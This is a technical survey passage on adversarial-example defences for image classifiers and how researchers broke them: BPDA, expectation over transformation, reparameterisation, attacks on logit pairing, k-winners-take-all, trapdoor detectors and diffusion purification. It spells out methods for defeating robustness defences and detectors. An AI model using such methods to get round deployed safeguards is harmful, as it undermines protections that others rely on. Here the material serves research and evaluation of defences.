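The encoding does stop some changes. With ten levels and a budget of 0.031, a pixel at 0.66 can only reach values between 0.629 and 0.691, so its code cannot change. But a pixel at 0.68 can cross 0.7 and switch on a bit that stands for a tenth of the brightness range, over three times the budget. If pixel values are spread evenly, 31% of them lie close enough below a threshold to cross it. The attacker can therefore shift the code by 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.031 on average, as much as the raw pixels, but with the shift concentrated in fewer pixels.

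### Deriving BPDA

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is easiest to see for a defence that cleans up the image before an ordinary classifier receives it. Let g be the clean-up step and L(u) the classifier's loss on the cleaned image u. By the chain rule,

∇ₓL(g(x)) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

where J_g is the matrix of derivatives of g. The attacker can compute the second factor as usual, so J_g is the only obstacle. It may be zero, undefined or wrong. But a clean-up step has to return nearly the same picture, or it would ruin accuracy on ordinary images, so g(x) ≈ x. The function that returns its input unchanged has the identity matrix as its derivative, and Athalye and colleagues put that in place of J_g:

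∇ₓL(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤL(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

In practice the attacker runs the real clean-up step, computes the classifier's gradient at its output and applies that gradient to the original image.

Two functions can have similar values but very different derivatives. Rounding to the nearest tenth never changes a value by more than 0.05, yet its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Substituting the derivative of g(x) = x works because an attack moves values by more than one rounding step, and the average slope of the rounding function across several steps is 1, the same as the slope of g.

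The general version handles a layer without a usable gradient anywhere in the network. The attacker finds a smooth function close to that layer, runs the real layer on the forward pass and differentiates the smooth function on the backward pass. Using the smooth function on both passes is simpler, but it was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend, probably because the attacker is then optimising against a network without the defence.

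For thermometer encoding, the stand-in is

τ̂(x)_k = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

At x = 0.66 with ten levels, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding each number up recovers the code 1111110000. The paper prints the formula with rounding down, which is evidently a mistake, since it would turn all ten numbers into zeros. The stand-in has a slope of 1 for the six bits that are on and 0 for the four that are off, so the pixel's estimated gradient is the sum of the loss's derivatives with respect to the first six bits.

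This estimate is crude because it counts the first five bits and ignores the seventh, although a small change to the pixel can only flip the sixth or seventh. It was still good enough when averaged over many steps. BPDA reduced the accuracy of the network with ordinary training to 1% at a budget of 0.015. At 0.031, BPDA reduced it to 0%, compared with 50% under LS-PGA.

The adversarially trained version's accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. Mądry and colleagues' network, which has no encoding, kept 47% at the same budget, so adding the encoding to adversarial training had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the network being trained only against LS-PGA and not on the examples that BPDA finds. Later in 2018, *Stochastic Substitute Training* described another attack that produced adversarial examples for a thermometer-encoded CIFAR-10 network, using four substitute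 models instead of the network's gradient.

### A detector built on nearest neighbours

Xingjun Ma and colleagues had studied local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how the other images are spread around a given one. Take the k nearest images in a batch of clean ones, and let rᵢ be the distance to the i-th nearest. Then

LID(x) = −( (1/k) · Σᵢ log( rᵢ(x) / r_k(x) ) )⁻¹

With neighbours at distances 1, 2, 4 and 8, the LID is about 1. With neighbours at 7, 7.5, 7.8 and 8, it is about 18, because they are all at nearly the same distance. Ma and colleagues computed the LID from the activations at each layer of the network. Adversarial examples from existing attacks had much higher values than ordinary images, so a simple classifier could tell them apart.

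They also tried to fool the detector by adding a penalty on high LID to the attack, but it never succeeded. This attack could change the image by any amount, so total failure meant that the search had got stuck. Athalye and colleagues attributed the problem to changes in which images are nearest to the attacked image. The gradient is based on distances to the current nearest images, but others become the nearest as the attacked image moves, so the gradient no longer points in the right direction.

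The attackers ignored the detector and attacked only the plain classifier until it was highly confident in the wrong class. The detector passed 97% of the resulting images as benign, compared with 98% of unmodified images. Accuracy fell to 2% at a budget of 0.015. The study's summary gives 5% at 0.031, and the detector fails on either figure, but the difference is odd. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so accuracy should be no higher.

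Ma and colleagues replied that they had never intended LID as a defence. The study reports this but includes LID anyway, because readers might try to use it as one. The count of seven therefore includes one method that Ma and colleagues had proposed only for studying adversarial examples.

### Random networks and the average gradient

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, treated attack and defence as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games the best strategy is generally to randomise. Their defence, SAP, therefore switches off a random set of activations in each layer every time the network runs:

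1. Give each activation h_j the probability p_j = |h_j| / Σ_k |h_k|.
2. Draw r times from these probabilities, with replacement.
3. Set every activation that never came up to zero.
4. Divide each of the others by 1 − (1 − p_j)^r, its chance of coming up at least once.

If a layer has activations 6, 3 and 1, and r = 3, they survive with probabilities 0.936, 0.657 and 0.271, and become 6.41, 4.57 and 3.69 if they do. Large activations are therefore likely to survive, although the study describes this the wrong way round. The division in step 4 keeps each activation's average unchanged, so Dhillon and colleagues could add SAP to a trained network without retraining it.

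An attacker who computes one gradient gets the gradient of one pruned network, and the next input will meet a different one. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and other colleagues had introduced in 2017, aims at the average loss instead. Let t be one random draw of the defence and L(t(x)) the loss under that draw. The average over all draws is a weighted sum, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

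∇ₓ E_t[ L(t(x)) ] = E_t[ ∇ₓL(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(tᵢ(x))

The attacker draws n samples, averages their gradients and takes an ordinary PGD step. Even a few samples help a lot. If a pixel's gradient averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise is normal, then the sign is right 58% of the time with one sample, 74% with ten and 98% with a hundred. PGD also draws new samples at every step, so many of the remaining errors cancel.

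Dhillon and colleagues had already worked out that the attacker's best single step follows the sign of the average gradient, and estimated that average by sampling. According to the study, they tested SAP only with single steps, but the March 2018 version of their paper includes an iterative attack, which they describe as "much more expensive and noisier" than the same attack on an ordinary network.

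Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step, which takes only about ten times as much computation. They also had to fix a numerical problem, because step 4 divides by a number very close to zero when an activation has a tiny p_j, and the gradient explodes. Accuracy then fell to 9% at 0.015 and to zero at 0.031. Since SAP can give different answers for the same image, they also applied a stricter test that counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs. Accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%.

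### The "impossible" attack on random resizing

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, randomized the input image. Their defence enlarges a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame of zeros. This gives 12,528 possible patterns. On images that the networks had classified correctly, the defence lowered accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points.

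Xie and colleagues argued that iterative attacks fit their changes to one exact network, so a slight shift or rescaling destroys the pattern. Their first results supported this. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced an undefended Inception v3 to 0% accuracy, but with the random layers added, the network classified 96.9% of the same images correctly. The test favoured the defence, though, because the attacker didn't know about the random layers and the attack minimises the change needed to cause an error. The resulting image may lie only just across the decision boundary, and resizing can easily bring it back. FGSM changes an image by the full amount allowed, even when a smaller change would cause an error. When that amount was 10 units on the 0–255 scale, the network with random layers classified only 52.4% of the images correctly.

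They then let the attacker know about the defence and attack several fixed patterns at once. The strongest such attack reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 32.8%. An attack on all 12,528 patterns would be stronger still, but they called it "computationally impossible" and said it "may not even converge".

In EOT, the attacker draws a few new patterns at each step rather than using all of them, much as training draws a new batch of images rather than computing the loss on the whole dataset. Changes to an image made for a few fixed patterns overfit to those patterns and fail on others. By drawing new patterns each time, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031, and the network gave the attacker's chosen class for every image, again under the ten-out-of-ten rule.

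Xie and colleagues had also combined their layers with Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained network. That combination came second of 107 teams in a 2017 competition, with a normalised score of 0.924, while the ensemble-trained network alone scored 0.773 and ranked 56th. The study's 0% is for random resizing and padding alone, so we can't infer from it how the competition entry would have fared against EOT. In their talk, Athalye and colleagues said they had not usually tried combining defences with adversarial training.

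Several of these papers argue that a defence helps by making attacks take more computation, and the study rejects this argument in general. If two models are otherwise equally robust, the second is not more robust just because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds on it and one second on the first. Xie and colleagues had claimed a slowdown far greater than tenfold, but the attacker did not need the search they had called impossible.

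Randomised defences remained popular. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) attributed the apparent robustness of networks with injected noise largely to obfuscated gradients.

### Input transformations

Chuan Guo and colleagues tested five ways of altering an ImageNet picture before classifying it, and attacking these defences required both EOT and BPDA. Cropping and rescaling is random but has a derivative, so EOT was enough. JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels involve no randomness, but they have no useful derivative, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in.

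The two strongest transformations are random and lack a usable derivative. Total variance minimisation drops random pixels and fills them in as smoothly as it can. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images, joined so that the seams don't show. Guo and colleagues reported over 60% accuracy for the strongest defences. They had not managed a white-box attack, and they considered the attacker's ignorance of the random draws "particularly crucial in developing strong defenses".

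Athalye and colleagues used BPDA within each sample and EOT across samples, which reduced accuracy to 0% and reached every target class they had chosen. The study's text gives the budget as a root-mean-square change of 0.05, the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered, but its summary table gives 0.005. Guo and colleagues replied that quilting may be stronger if the attacker lacks complete information about the exact quilting process. That may well be true, but the original claim was about a white-box attacker, who is better informed.

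### PixelDefend and vanishing gradients

Two of the papers used a generative model, which learns what ordinary images look like, to repair an image before classification. PixelDefend, by Yang Song and colleagues, is based on the idea that adversarial examples are improbable images. It uses a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, to approximate the most probable image near the input. It goes through the image in order and sets each value to the most probable one within a small distance of the original.

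Each choice depends on all the earlier ones, so the derivative of the output with respect to the input passes through a chain of network evaluations, one for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Multiplying the derivative by 0.99 at every step would shrink it to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its original size, and multiplying it by 1.01 would increase it by a factor of about 2 × 10¹³. Song and colleagues dismissed attacks that differentiate through the whole system, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation needed. They claimed 46% accuracy at 0.031 with an ordinarily trained classifier.

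Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating through PixelDefend's purifier. They ran the purifier on the forward pass, replaced it with the identity function on the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to 9%. They used PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, because a trained copy was available. PixelDefend added no robustness when placed in front of an adversarially trained classifier.

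### Reparameterisation, and why Defense-GAN partly held

The study's third technique also avoids differentiating through the repair step, but does so by restricting which images the attacker considers. Write the image as x = h(z), where h is smooth and produces only images that the repair step g leaves alone:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, and therefore f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

Here f is the classifier. The attacker searches over z, and g drops out of the calculation.

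In Defense-GAN, by Pouya Samangouei and colleagues, the defender first trains a generator G, which turns a list of random numbers z into an image resembling the training data. To classify an image x, the system looks for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead. It searches for z by running many steps of gradient descent from several random starting points. Samangouei and colleagues attacked the system by differentiating through all of those steps. With no limit on the size of the change to the image, their attack fooled their most vulnerable model 30% of the time and their strongest less than 5% of the time. An unlimited attack should always succeed, so the gradient was evidently broken.

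If the search for z were perfect, any image that G can produce would pass through unchanged. Athalye and colleagues therefore took h = G and looked for an adversarial example among the generator's own images by minimising

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is a loss that is low when the classifier is wrong. This requires differentiating through the generator only once. After 50,000 steps, which took under a minute per image, the attack succeeded on every image. The average change was 1.46 times what an undefended classifier required. Restricting the classifier to images that the generator can produce thus gives little protection, because those images include adversarial examples.

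But these examples did not fool Defense-GAN, because its search for z is imperfect. Given G(z*) as input, gradient descent usually stops at some other z and returns a different image, which the classifier may well label correctly. The condition g(h(z)) = h(z) therefore does not hold, so reparameterisation fails. The perfect search that Defense-GAN's designers were aiming for would have made the defence weaker.

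Athalye and colleagues fell back on BPDA with the identity as the stand-in, and this succeeded on 45% of images, leaving 55% accuracy. (They give the success rate as 50% in an appendix.) The identity is probably a rough approximation here because the search moves images in ways that have little to do with the attacker's change, which is also why the other attack failed. The successful attacks also made large changes. Their limit of 0.0051 per pixel corresponds to a straight-line distance of about 4.0, whereas changes averaging 1.45 were enough to fool an undefended classifier.

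The 55% is again only an upper bound, and in their talk Athalye and colleagues listed Defense-GAN among the targets they would like others to attack. Samangouei and colleagues had not shown that it worked on CIFAR-10's photographs, so the study tested it only on MNIST, a much easier task. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had independently arrived at almost the same defence in 2017. They had also found the attack on the generator's images, and they used adversarial training to make the classifier more resistant to it. The study did not test that version. Reparameterisation defeated only the idealised Defense-GAN, and the study had to use BPDA to attack both generative defences as built.

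### The two that survived

The two papers whose claims held up both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network has no rounding, random numbers or long loops that would spoil its gradient. Athalye and colleagues noted that Mądry and colleagues' paper had checked for all the warning signs of obfuscated gradients listed in the new study. Athalye and colleagues also cautioned that Kurakin and colleagues had found adversarial training difficult at ImageNet scale.

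The other defence that survived was cascade adversarial training, by Taesik Na and colleagues. It trains one network, uses it to generate iterative adversarial examples, and adds them to the training data of a second network, which otherwise trains on single-step examples. An extra loss term keeps the second network's outputs for clean and altered images similar. As in ensemble adversarial training, some of the examples come from a network that stays fixed during training.

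This defence does not count as broken because Na and colleagues had tested it with a strong iterative attack, the Carlini–Wagner attack, and reported the poor result. They claimed 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where Mądry and colleagues' network has over 70%. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, which does count as broken, still had 30% accuracy at twice that budget.

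## Logit pairing, k-winners-take-all and trapdoors

Three defences from 2018 to 2020 changed the loss surface in different ways. Adversarial logit pairing, an addition to adversarial training, unintentionally made the surface bumpy. K-winners-take-all was designed to fill the surface with jumps and so make the gradient useless. Trapdoors left the gradient usable but planted errors that attacks would find by following it, so that a detector could recognise those attacks. Stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of the released logit-pairing and k-winners-take-all networks to below 4%, and got past the original trapdoor detector every time.

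### Pairing the scores

In early 2018, nobody had yet made multi-step adversarial training work on ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, managed it with an Inception v3 network, which took about six days on 53 graphics cards. They trained on a mixture of unaltered and adversarial images, but the network kept only 3.9% accuracy under white-box attacks at 16/255. They then added a penalty on the difference between the raw scores, or logits, of each image and its adversarial version:

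J + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ ‖z(xᵢ) − z(x̃ᵢ)‖²

Here J is the adversarial training loss on a batch of m images, x̃ᵢ is the adversarial version of image xᵢ, z gives the raw scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a picture of a cat scores 8 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "car", and its adversarial version scores 5, 4 and 0. The network classifies both correctly, and the usual loss on the altered picture is only 0.32. The squared difference between the two sets of scores is 13, so the penalty still pushes the network to score the pictures alike. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network that the altered picture shows a cat. Kannan and colleagues argued that pairing also teaches it that both pictures show the same cat, which should make it rely on meaningful features such as the position of the ears.

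With the penalty, accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% to 27.9%, and a ResNet-101 network reached 30.2%. The attacks took at most 10 steps and were targeted, meaning each aimed at a particular wrong class. Kannan and colleagues called this the state of the art, but acknowledged that they had no proof of robustness and that someone might develop a better attack.

They also tried two methods that need less computation because they use no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of two randomly chosen training images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large scores. With random noise added to the training images, logit squeezing gave 86.4% accuracy on MNIST under PGD with a budget of 0.3. It is hard to see why either penalty would move the decision boundary away from the images. As with distillation, rescaling the scores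 doesn't move it. Smaller scores should also have little effect on PGD, which uses only the gradient's signs, so these results needed another explanation.

### A thousand steps instead of ten

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked an ImageNet network that the defenders had released. The released test code ran PGD for 20 steps, and raising this to 100 substantially lowered the accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255, the network gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images and the right class for 0.6%.

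Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said in private correspondence that their published figures came from different, unreleased models. The released model was a residual network, while the 27.9% came from an Inception v3. The released model was also trained to classify only unaltered images, so adversarial images affected its training only through the pairing penalty. The 0.6% therefore doesn't directly disprove the 27.9%, but outsiders could not check that figure.

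Testing against targeted attacks also favoured the defence. Athalye and colleagues had recommended targeted attacks for ImageNet because an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of dog to another. Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that this recommendation makes sense for evaluating an attack. Making the model predict a chosen class is harder than causing any error, so targeted attacks are easier for a defence to resist. The untargeted attack by Engstrom and colleagues reduced the model's accuracy to 0.1%.

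They also plotted the loss around test images, with the sign of the gradient as one axis and a random pattern of +1s and −1s as the other. Logit pairing sometimes lowered the loss close to the image and made the surrounding surface "bumpier" than that of an ordinary network. PGD needed more steps to converge on such a surface, which explains why a short attack made the network look robust.

The penalty itself may encourage these bumps, since Li and colleagues later traced gradient masking in TRADES to a similar term.

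### Longer steps and more starting points

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, used larger steps and many starting points to keep the search from getting stuck on bumps. The usual PGD attack on MNIST takes 40 steps of 2.55/255 within a budget of 76.5/255. After trying many settings, they chose 200 steps of 50/255. Each step is nearly two-thirds of the budget and can jump over small bumps. They repeated the attack from 10,000 random starting points and counted an image as robust only if every attempt failed.

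Many attempts therefore help when very few starting points lead to an error. If one in a thousand does, a single attempt nearly always fails, but the chance that 10,000 attempts all fail is below 0.01%. On a network trained with clean logit pairing, Mosbach and colleagues found images for which only a good starting point gave a loss above log 10. Above that value, the right class has a probability below one tenth and cannot rank first among ten classes. In a similar earlier test by Mądry and colleagues on their adversarially trained networks, the final losses for each image clustered tightly.

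The table gives accuracy under three versions of PGD. The attacks on Tiny ImageNet were targeted and had a budget of 16/255, and the one in the last column used 100 starting points.

| Dataset and training | Usual settings | Longer and more steps | Many starting points as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
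| MNIST, adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released logit-pairing network | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training with pairing | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The two low-compute methods gave almost no robustness. On Tiny ImageNet, the released network looked more robust than an adversarially trained one under the usual attack, but was far less robust under the strongest attack.

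Mosbach and colleagues also attacked logit squeezing with SPSA, which estimates the slope from changes in the loss after small random steps instead of computing the gradient. It did not break the defence, leaving 54.1% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 39.0% for the improved PGD attack from a single starting point. A loss surface with many local peaks can trap any search that moves in small steps, whether or not it computes a gradient.

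### What pairing adds to adversarial training

Adversarial logit pairing did better than the methods that need little computation. On MNIST it matched adversarial training even when the rest of the loss used only unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, it kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for the best network that used adversarial training alone.

Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended adding the penalty to training on an equal mix of unaltered and adversarial images. On Tiny ImageNet, this raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 13.5%. But those networks had trained on targeted examples, and switching to untargeted ones without pairing gave 17.9%. Adding pairing then raised accuracy under attack to 20.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 54.7% to 37.4%. These gains are far smaller than the original jump from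 3.9% to 27.9%.

Mosbach and colleagues said it was unclear whether even the remaining gain was real robustness or came from a distorted loss surface. Plotting the surface can't settle this. On MNIST, the loss of the network trained with adversarial logit pairing had a local peak at the original image, which would hinder an attack, yet the network kept 88.9% accuracy against an attack with 10,000 restarts.

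### Keeping only the largest activations

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to ruin the model's gradient. They cited work suggesting that accurate classifiers always have adversarial examples, and asked whether a defender could make these examples "evasive rather than eliminated". They knew that Athalye and colleagues had broken earlier defences of this kind, but thought those defences had only obscured a gradient that attackers could still approximate.

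They changed only the activation function, which most networks apply to the outputs of each layer. In place of the usual ReLU, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) looks at the whole layer and keeps its k largest values:

φ_k(a)_j = a_j if a_j is among the k largest values in a, and 0 otherwise

The defender sets k as a fixed share γ of the layer's size, such as a tenth.

Suppose a layer has activations 5, 3.01, 2.99 and 1, and k = 2. The layer passes on 5, 3.01, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image makes the activations 5, 2.99, 3.01 and 1, it passes on 5, 0, 3.01 and 0. If a unit in the next layer gives the second value a weight of 0.5 and the third a weight of −0.5, their combined contribution to its input falls from about 1.5 to about −1.5. ReLU causes no such jump, because its output falls gradually to zero as the activation does.

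When value j replaces value i among the k winners, the next layer's input jumps by a\*(W_j − W_i), where a\* is the value at which they tie and W_i and W_j are their weights. A smaller k raises a\*, which makes the jumps larger. A jump in an early layer can also change which values win in every later layer. Between jumps the network is linear, so a computer can calculate its gradient correctly, but that gradient holds only until the next jump.

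Xiao and colleagues proved that these jumps are dense in a single wide layer with random weights. Scaling an input up or down keeps the activations in the same order, so only sideways movement matters. For a layer with m inputs and l units, every sideways change of at least √β times the input's length gives a different set of winners, with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, provided that l is at least of the order of

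(m/(γβ)) · log(m/(γβ))

Ignoring the logarithmic factor, making a layer four times as wide halves the distance at which the theorem guarantees a new set of winners. The theorem applies only before training, but attacks on trained networks also encountered frequent jumps.

### Why such a network can still learn

Xiao and colleagues argued that a network full of jumps can still be trained by following a gradient, because the jumps are dense when the image changes but sparse when the weights change. This is roughly because a network has many more weights than an image has pixels. They supported the argument with a second theorem, under which different training images activate completely separate sets of units if a layer is wide enough. Training can then adjust the weights for one image almost without affecting the others.

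The theorem poorly describes the networks that Xiao and colleagues built. Its formal version keeps k fixed while the layer grows, so the share of active units shrinks towards zero. When each image activates a tenth of the units, at most ten images can have sets of active units with no overlap. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that in practice the sets overlap and are only weakly correlated.

Their remaining argument is more convincing. The training loss sums the losses of many images, and a small change in the weights alters the winners for only a few of them, so the jumps barely affect the total. When they plotted the loss against the weights during training, it was mostly smooth. They found that networks with γ below 0.2 learned slowly, so they started training at 0.2 and lowered γ in small steps. An attacker works on one image at a time and doesn't get this smoothing without doing the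 averaging separately.

### The claim and the transfer test

Xiao and colleagues measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the worst result from four white-box attacks with a budget of 0.031. Replacing ReLU with k-WTA raised it from 0.0% to 13.1% with ordinary training and from 43.6% to 50.7% with adversarial training, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3.6 and 4.6 points respectively. Xiao and colleagues knew of no smooth function that could replace k-WTA in a BPDA attack, and expected the errors of any such approximation to build up from layer to layer.

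They also looked for the usual sign of gradient masking, a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one, and didn't find it. Examples made on an independently trained copy of the adversarially trained network left 67.2% accuracy, while direct attack left 50.7%. But the copy had the same kind of jumps as the target, so its gradient may have been just as poor. In networks without adversarial training, examples transferred between two ReLU copies left 4.8% accuracy, while those transferred between two k-WTA copies left 71.2%.

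*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) calls this transfer test weak because the attacker could neither see the training data nor query the network. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* adds that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't normally disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50%.

### Averaging over nearby points

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* first ran PGD on the released k-WTA networks for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. The paper then plotted the correct class's lead over its nearest rival as the input moved in a random direction. This lead stayed roughly constant between sudden jumps, though the input changed by no more than 0.1% across the whole plot. The paper suggests that such jumps might even create errors where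 an ordinary network would have been confidently right.

Their successful attack replaced the gradient at the image with an average over its surroundings:

g(x) = (2/(σM)) · Σⱼ [ ∇ₓL(x + δⱼ) + ∇ₓL(x − δⱼ) ]

Each δⱼ is a random change drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = 8/255, equal to the whole budget, and the sum runs over M/2 = 10,000 pairs of points. Gradients from different pieces of the surface partly differ, and averaging cancels much of the difference while keeping any trend they share. EOT similarly averages gradients over a defence's random draws.

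After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the network with ordinary training and 0.16% for the one with adversarial training. The study gives the original claim for the adversarially trained network as 50.0%. The attack used about 2 million gradients per image, as many as the strongest MNIST attack on logit pairing. K-WTA made adversarial examples take a lot of computation to find but did not remove them.

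The printed formula may not match the attack the researchers ran. Their text describes a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from differences in the loss, but the formula averages ordinary gradients, and *Beware the Black-Box* classes the attack as white-box. The two methods can give different results on a surface with jumps. If the loss rises by 1 along each piece of a path and drops by 3 at each jump, it falls overall, even though every gradient along the path implies a rise. Averaging those gradients would miss the fall that comparing the loss at distant points would reveal.

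K-WTA also weakened adversarial training. The adversarially trained ReLU network had kept 43.6% accuracy under attack in Xiao and colleagues' own tests, while the k-WTA version kept almost none. During training, the eight-step PGD attack had presumably failed to find the worst changes on such a jagged surface, so the network never learned to resist them. Thermometer encoding had weakened adversarial training in the same way when Buckman and colleagues combined the two. The study leaves it as an exercise for the reader to find out whether k-WTA has a smooth stand-in suitable for BPDA.

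### Errors planted for the attacker to find

A defender can also let the attacker's search succeed and watch for the result. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, proposed planting weaknesses that are easier to find than a network's natural ones. They called these trapdoors, or honeypots, after the decoy systems that security teams use to lure intruders. The method borrows from backdoor attacks, except that here the defender plants the trigger:

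1. Choose the classes to protect, and a pattern for each.
2. Add each pattern to some of the training images, label them with the protected class, and train the network on these together with the ordinary images.
3. Record the trapdoor's signature S, which is the set of activations that the pattern produces at an inner layer.
4. When the network is in use, compare the activations g(x) of every input with S, and flag the input if cos(g(x), S) > φ, where φ is a threshold.

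Suppose the signature is (3, 0, 4, 0) and the threshold is 0.8. An input with activations (2, 1, 3, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the signature, so the detector flags it. An input with activations (0, 3, 1, 2) has a similarity of 0.21 and passes.

Training on the patterns creates a shortcut, a small change to an image that moves it into the protected class. An attack targeting that class should find the shortcut, and Shan and colleagues give a formal argument that the resulting images will have activations close to the trapdoor's. The loss surface is therefore designed to mislead, although its gradient is accurate and leads to a real error. The network still has its natural adversarial examples, but a search that follows the gradient tends to miss them.

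Shan and colleagues reported high detection rates against PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and BPDA, with little effect on ordinary classification. They also found that adversarial examples made on a copy of the network retrained to remove its trapdoors did not transfer to the protected network.

The trapdoor defence's basic threat model gives the attacker the network's weights but not its training data or the detector. If an attacker obtained the detector, the defender could replace it and the trapdoor. However, an attacker with the weights may be able to work out much of the secret without the detector. If ordinary attacks reliably end at the trapdoor, the attacker can run many of them and estimate the signature from the activations they have in common.

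### The partial break and the amended defence

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, defeated the baseline version of the defence, for which the defenders had claimed near-perfect detection. The detector caught 0% of his adversarial images, which stayed within the original limits on how much an image could be changed. The defenders had given him early access to an implementation, and he published a recording of the whole two-and-a-half-hour process.

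The detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one, fell to 0.02. Guessing would give 0.5. The adversarial image therefore looked less suspicious than the clean one in about 98% of comparisons. A defender could also flag images with unusually low suspicion scores, but an attacker could then aim for a score typical of clean images.

Shan and colleagues responded before the final version of their paper appeared. They wrote that they had worked with an outside collaborator, presumably Carlini, on attacks aimed at the trapdoor design, and acknowledged that these attacks weakened it. They added randomness to the defence and made it check more layers, but called their results on possible countermeasures preliminary. Carlini analysed only the baseline version and wrote that the changes mitigated his attack, so he called the break partial.

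A later attack defeated a version with at least some of that randomness. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) describes a detector that omits the same random sample of neurons from the signature and from its check of an input. This hides which activations count, but keeping the similarity low across the whole layer will probably keep it low on most samples of neurons too.

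Orthogonal PGD deals with the conflict between fooling the classifier and avoiding the detector. It removes from the classifier's gradient the part that would change the detector's score, so a small step towards the wrong class leaves that score almost unchanged. The researchers tested it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They had converted the defenders' network to another software library, which could have broken the detector, so they sent their results to Shan and colleagues, who confirmed that the images evaded detection.

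## Purifying inputs with diffusion models

Logit pairing, k-winners-take-all and trapdoors require the defender to retrain the classifier. Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and repairs each image before it is classified, as PixelDefend and Defense-GAN did in 2018. By 2022, researchers could make these repairs with diffusion models, much better generative models that produce pictures by removing noise in many small steps. The DiffPure paper, which introduced the best-known purifier of this kind, reported about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Attacks with better gradients reduced that to below 50%. How far below depends on how evaluators score a defence that can give a different answer each time it runs.

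### Learning to remove noise

To train a diffusion model, researchers take a clean image x, pick a time t between 0 and 1, draw a list z of independent normal random numbers, one for each pixel value, and mix the two:

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · z, where α_t = exp( −∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds )

The function β sets how fast the noise comes in. At t = 0 the image is untouched, and at t = 1 almost nothing is left of it. A network z_θ receives x_t and t and learns to guess the noise by minimising

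E ‖ z − z_θ(x_t, t) ‖²

Many pairs of image and noise could have produced the same x_t, so the best guess of the noise is its average over all of them. Dividing this guess by −√(1 − α_t) gives the score s_θ(x_t, t), an estimate of the direction in which the probability of noisy images increases fastest. Training uses no classifier or adversarial examples.

### How DiffPure uses it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, take a diffusion model that somebody has already trained and run it over a short stretch of time, from 0 to t\* and back:

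1. Add noise to the incoming image x_adv in one go: x_t\* = √α_t\* · x_adv + √(1 − α_t\*) · z.
2. Remove it in small steps of length h, drawing a new z at each one: x_{t−h} = x_t + ½hβ(t) · [ x_t + 2s_θ(x_t, t) ] + √(hβ(t)) · z.
3. Give the result, x₀, to an ordinary classifier.

For CIFAR-10, t\* is 0.1 and h is 0.001, so the second stage runs the denoising network 100 times.

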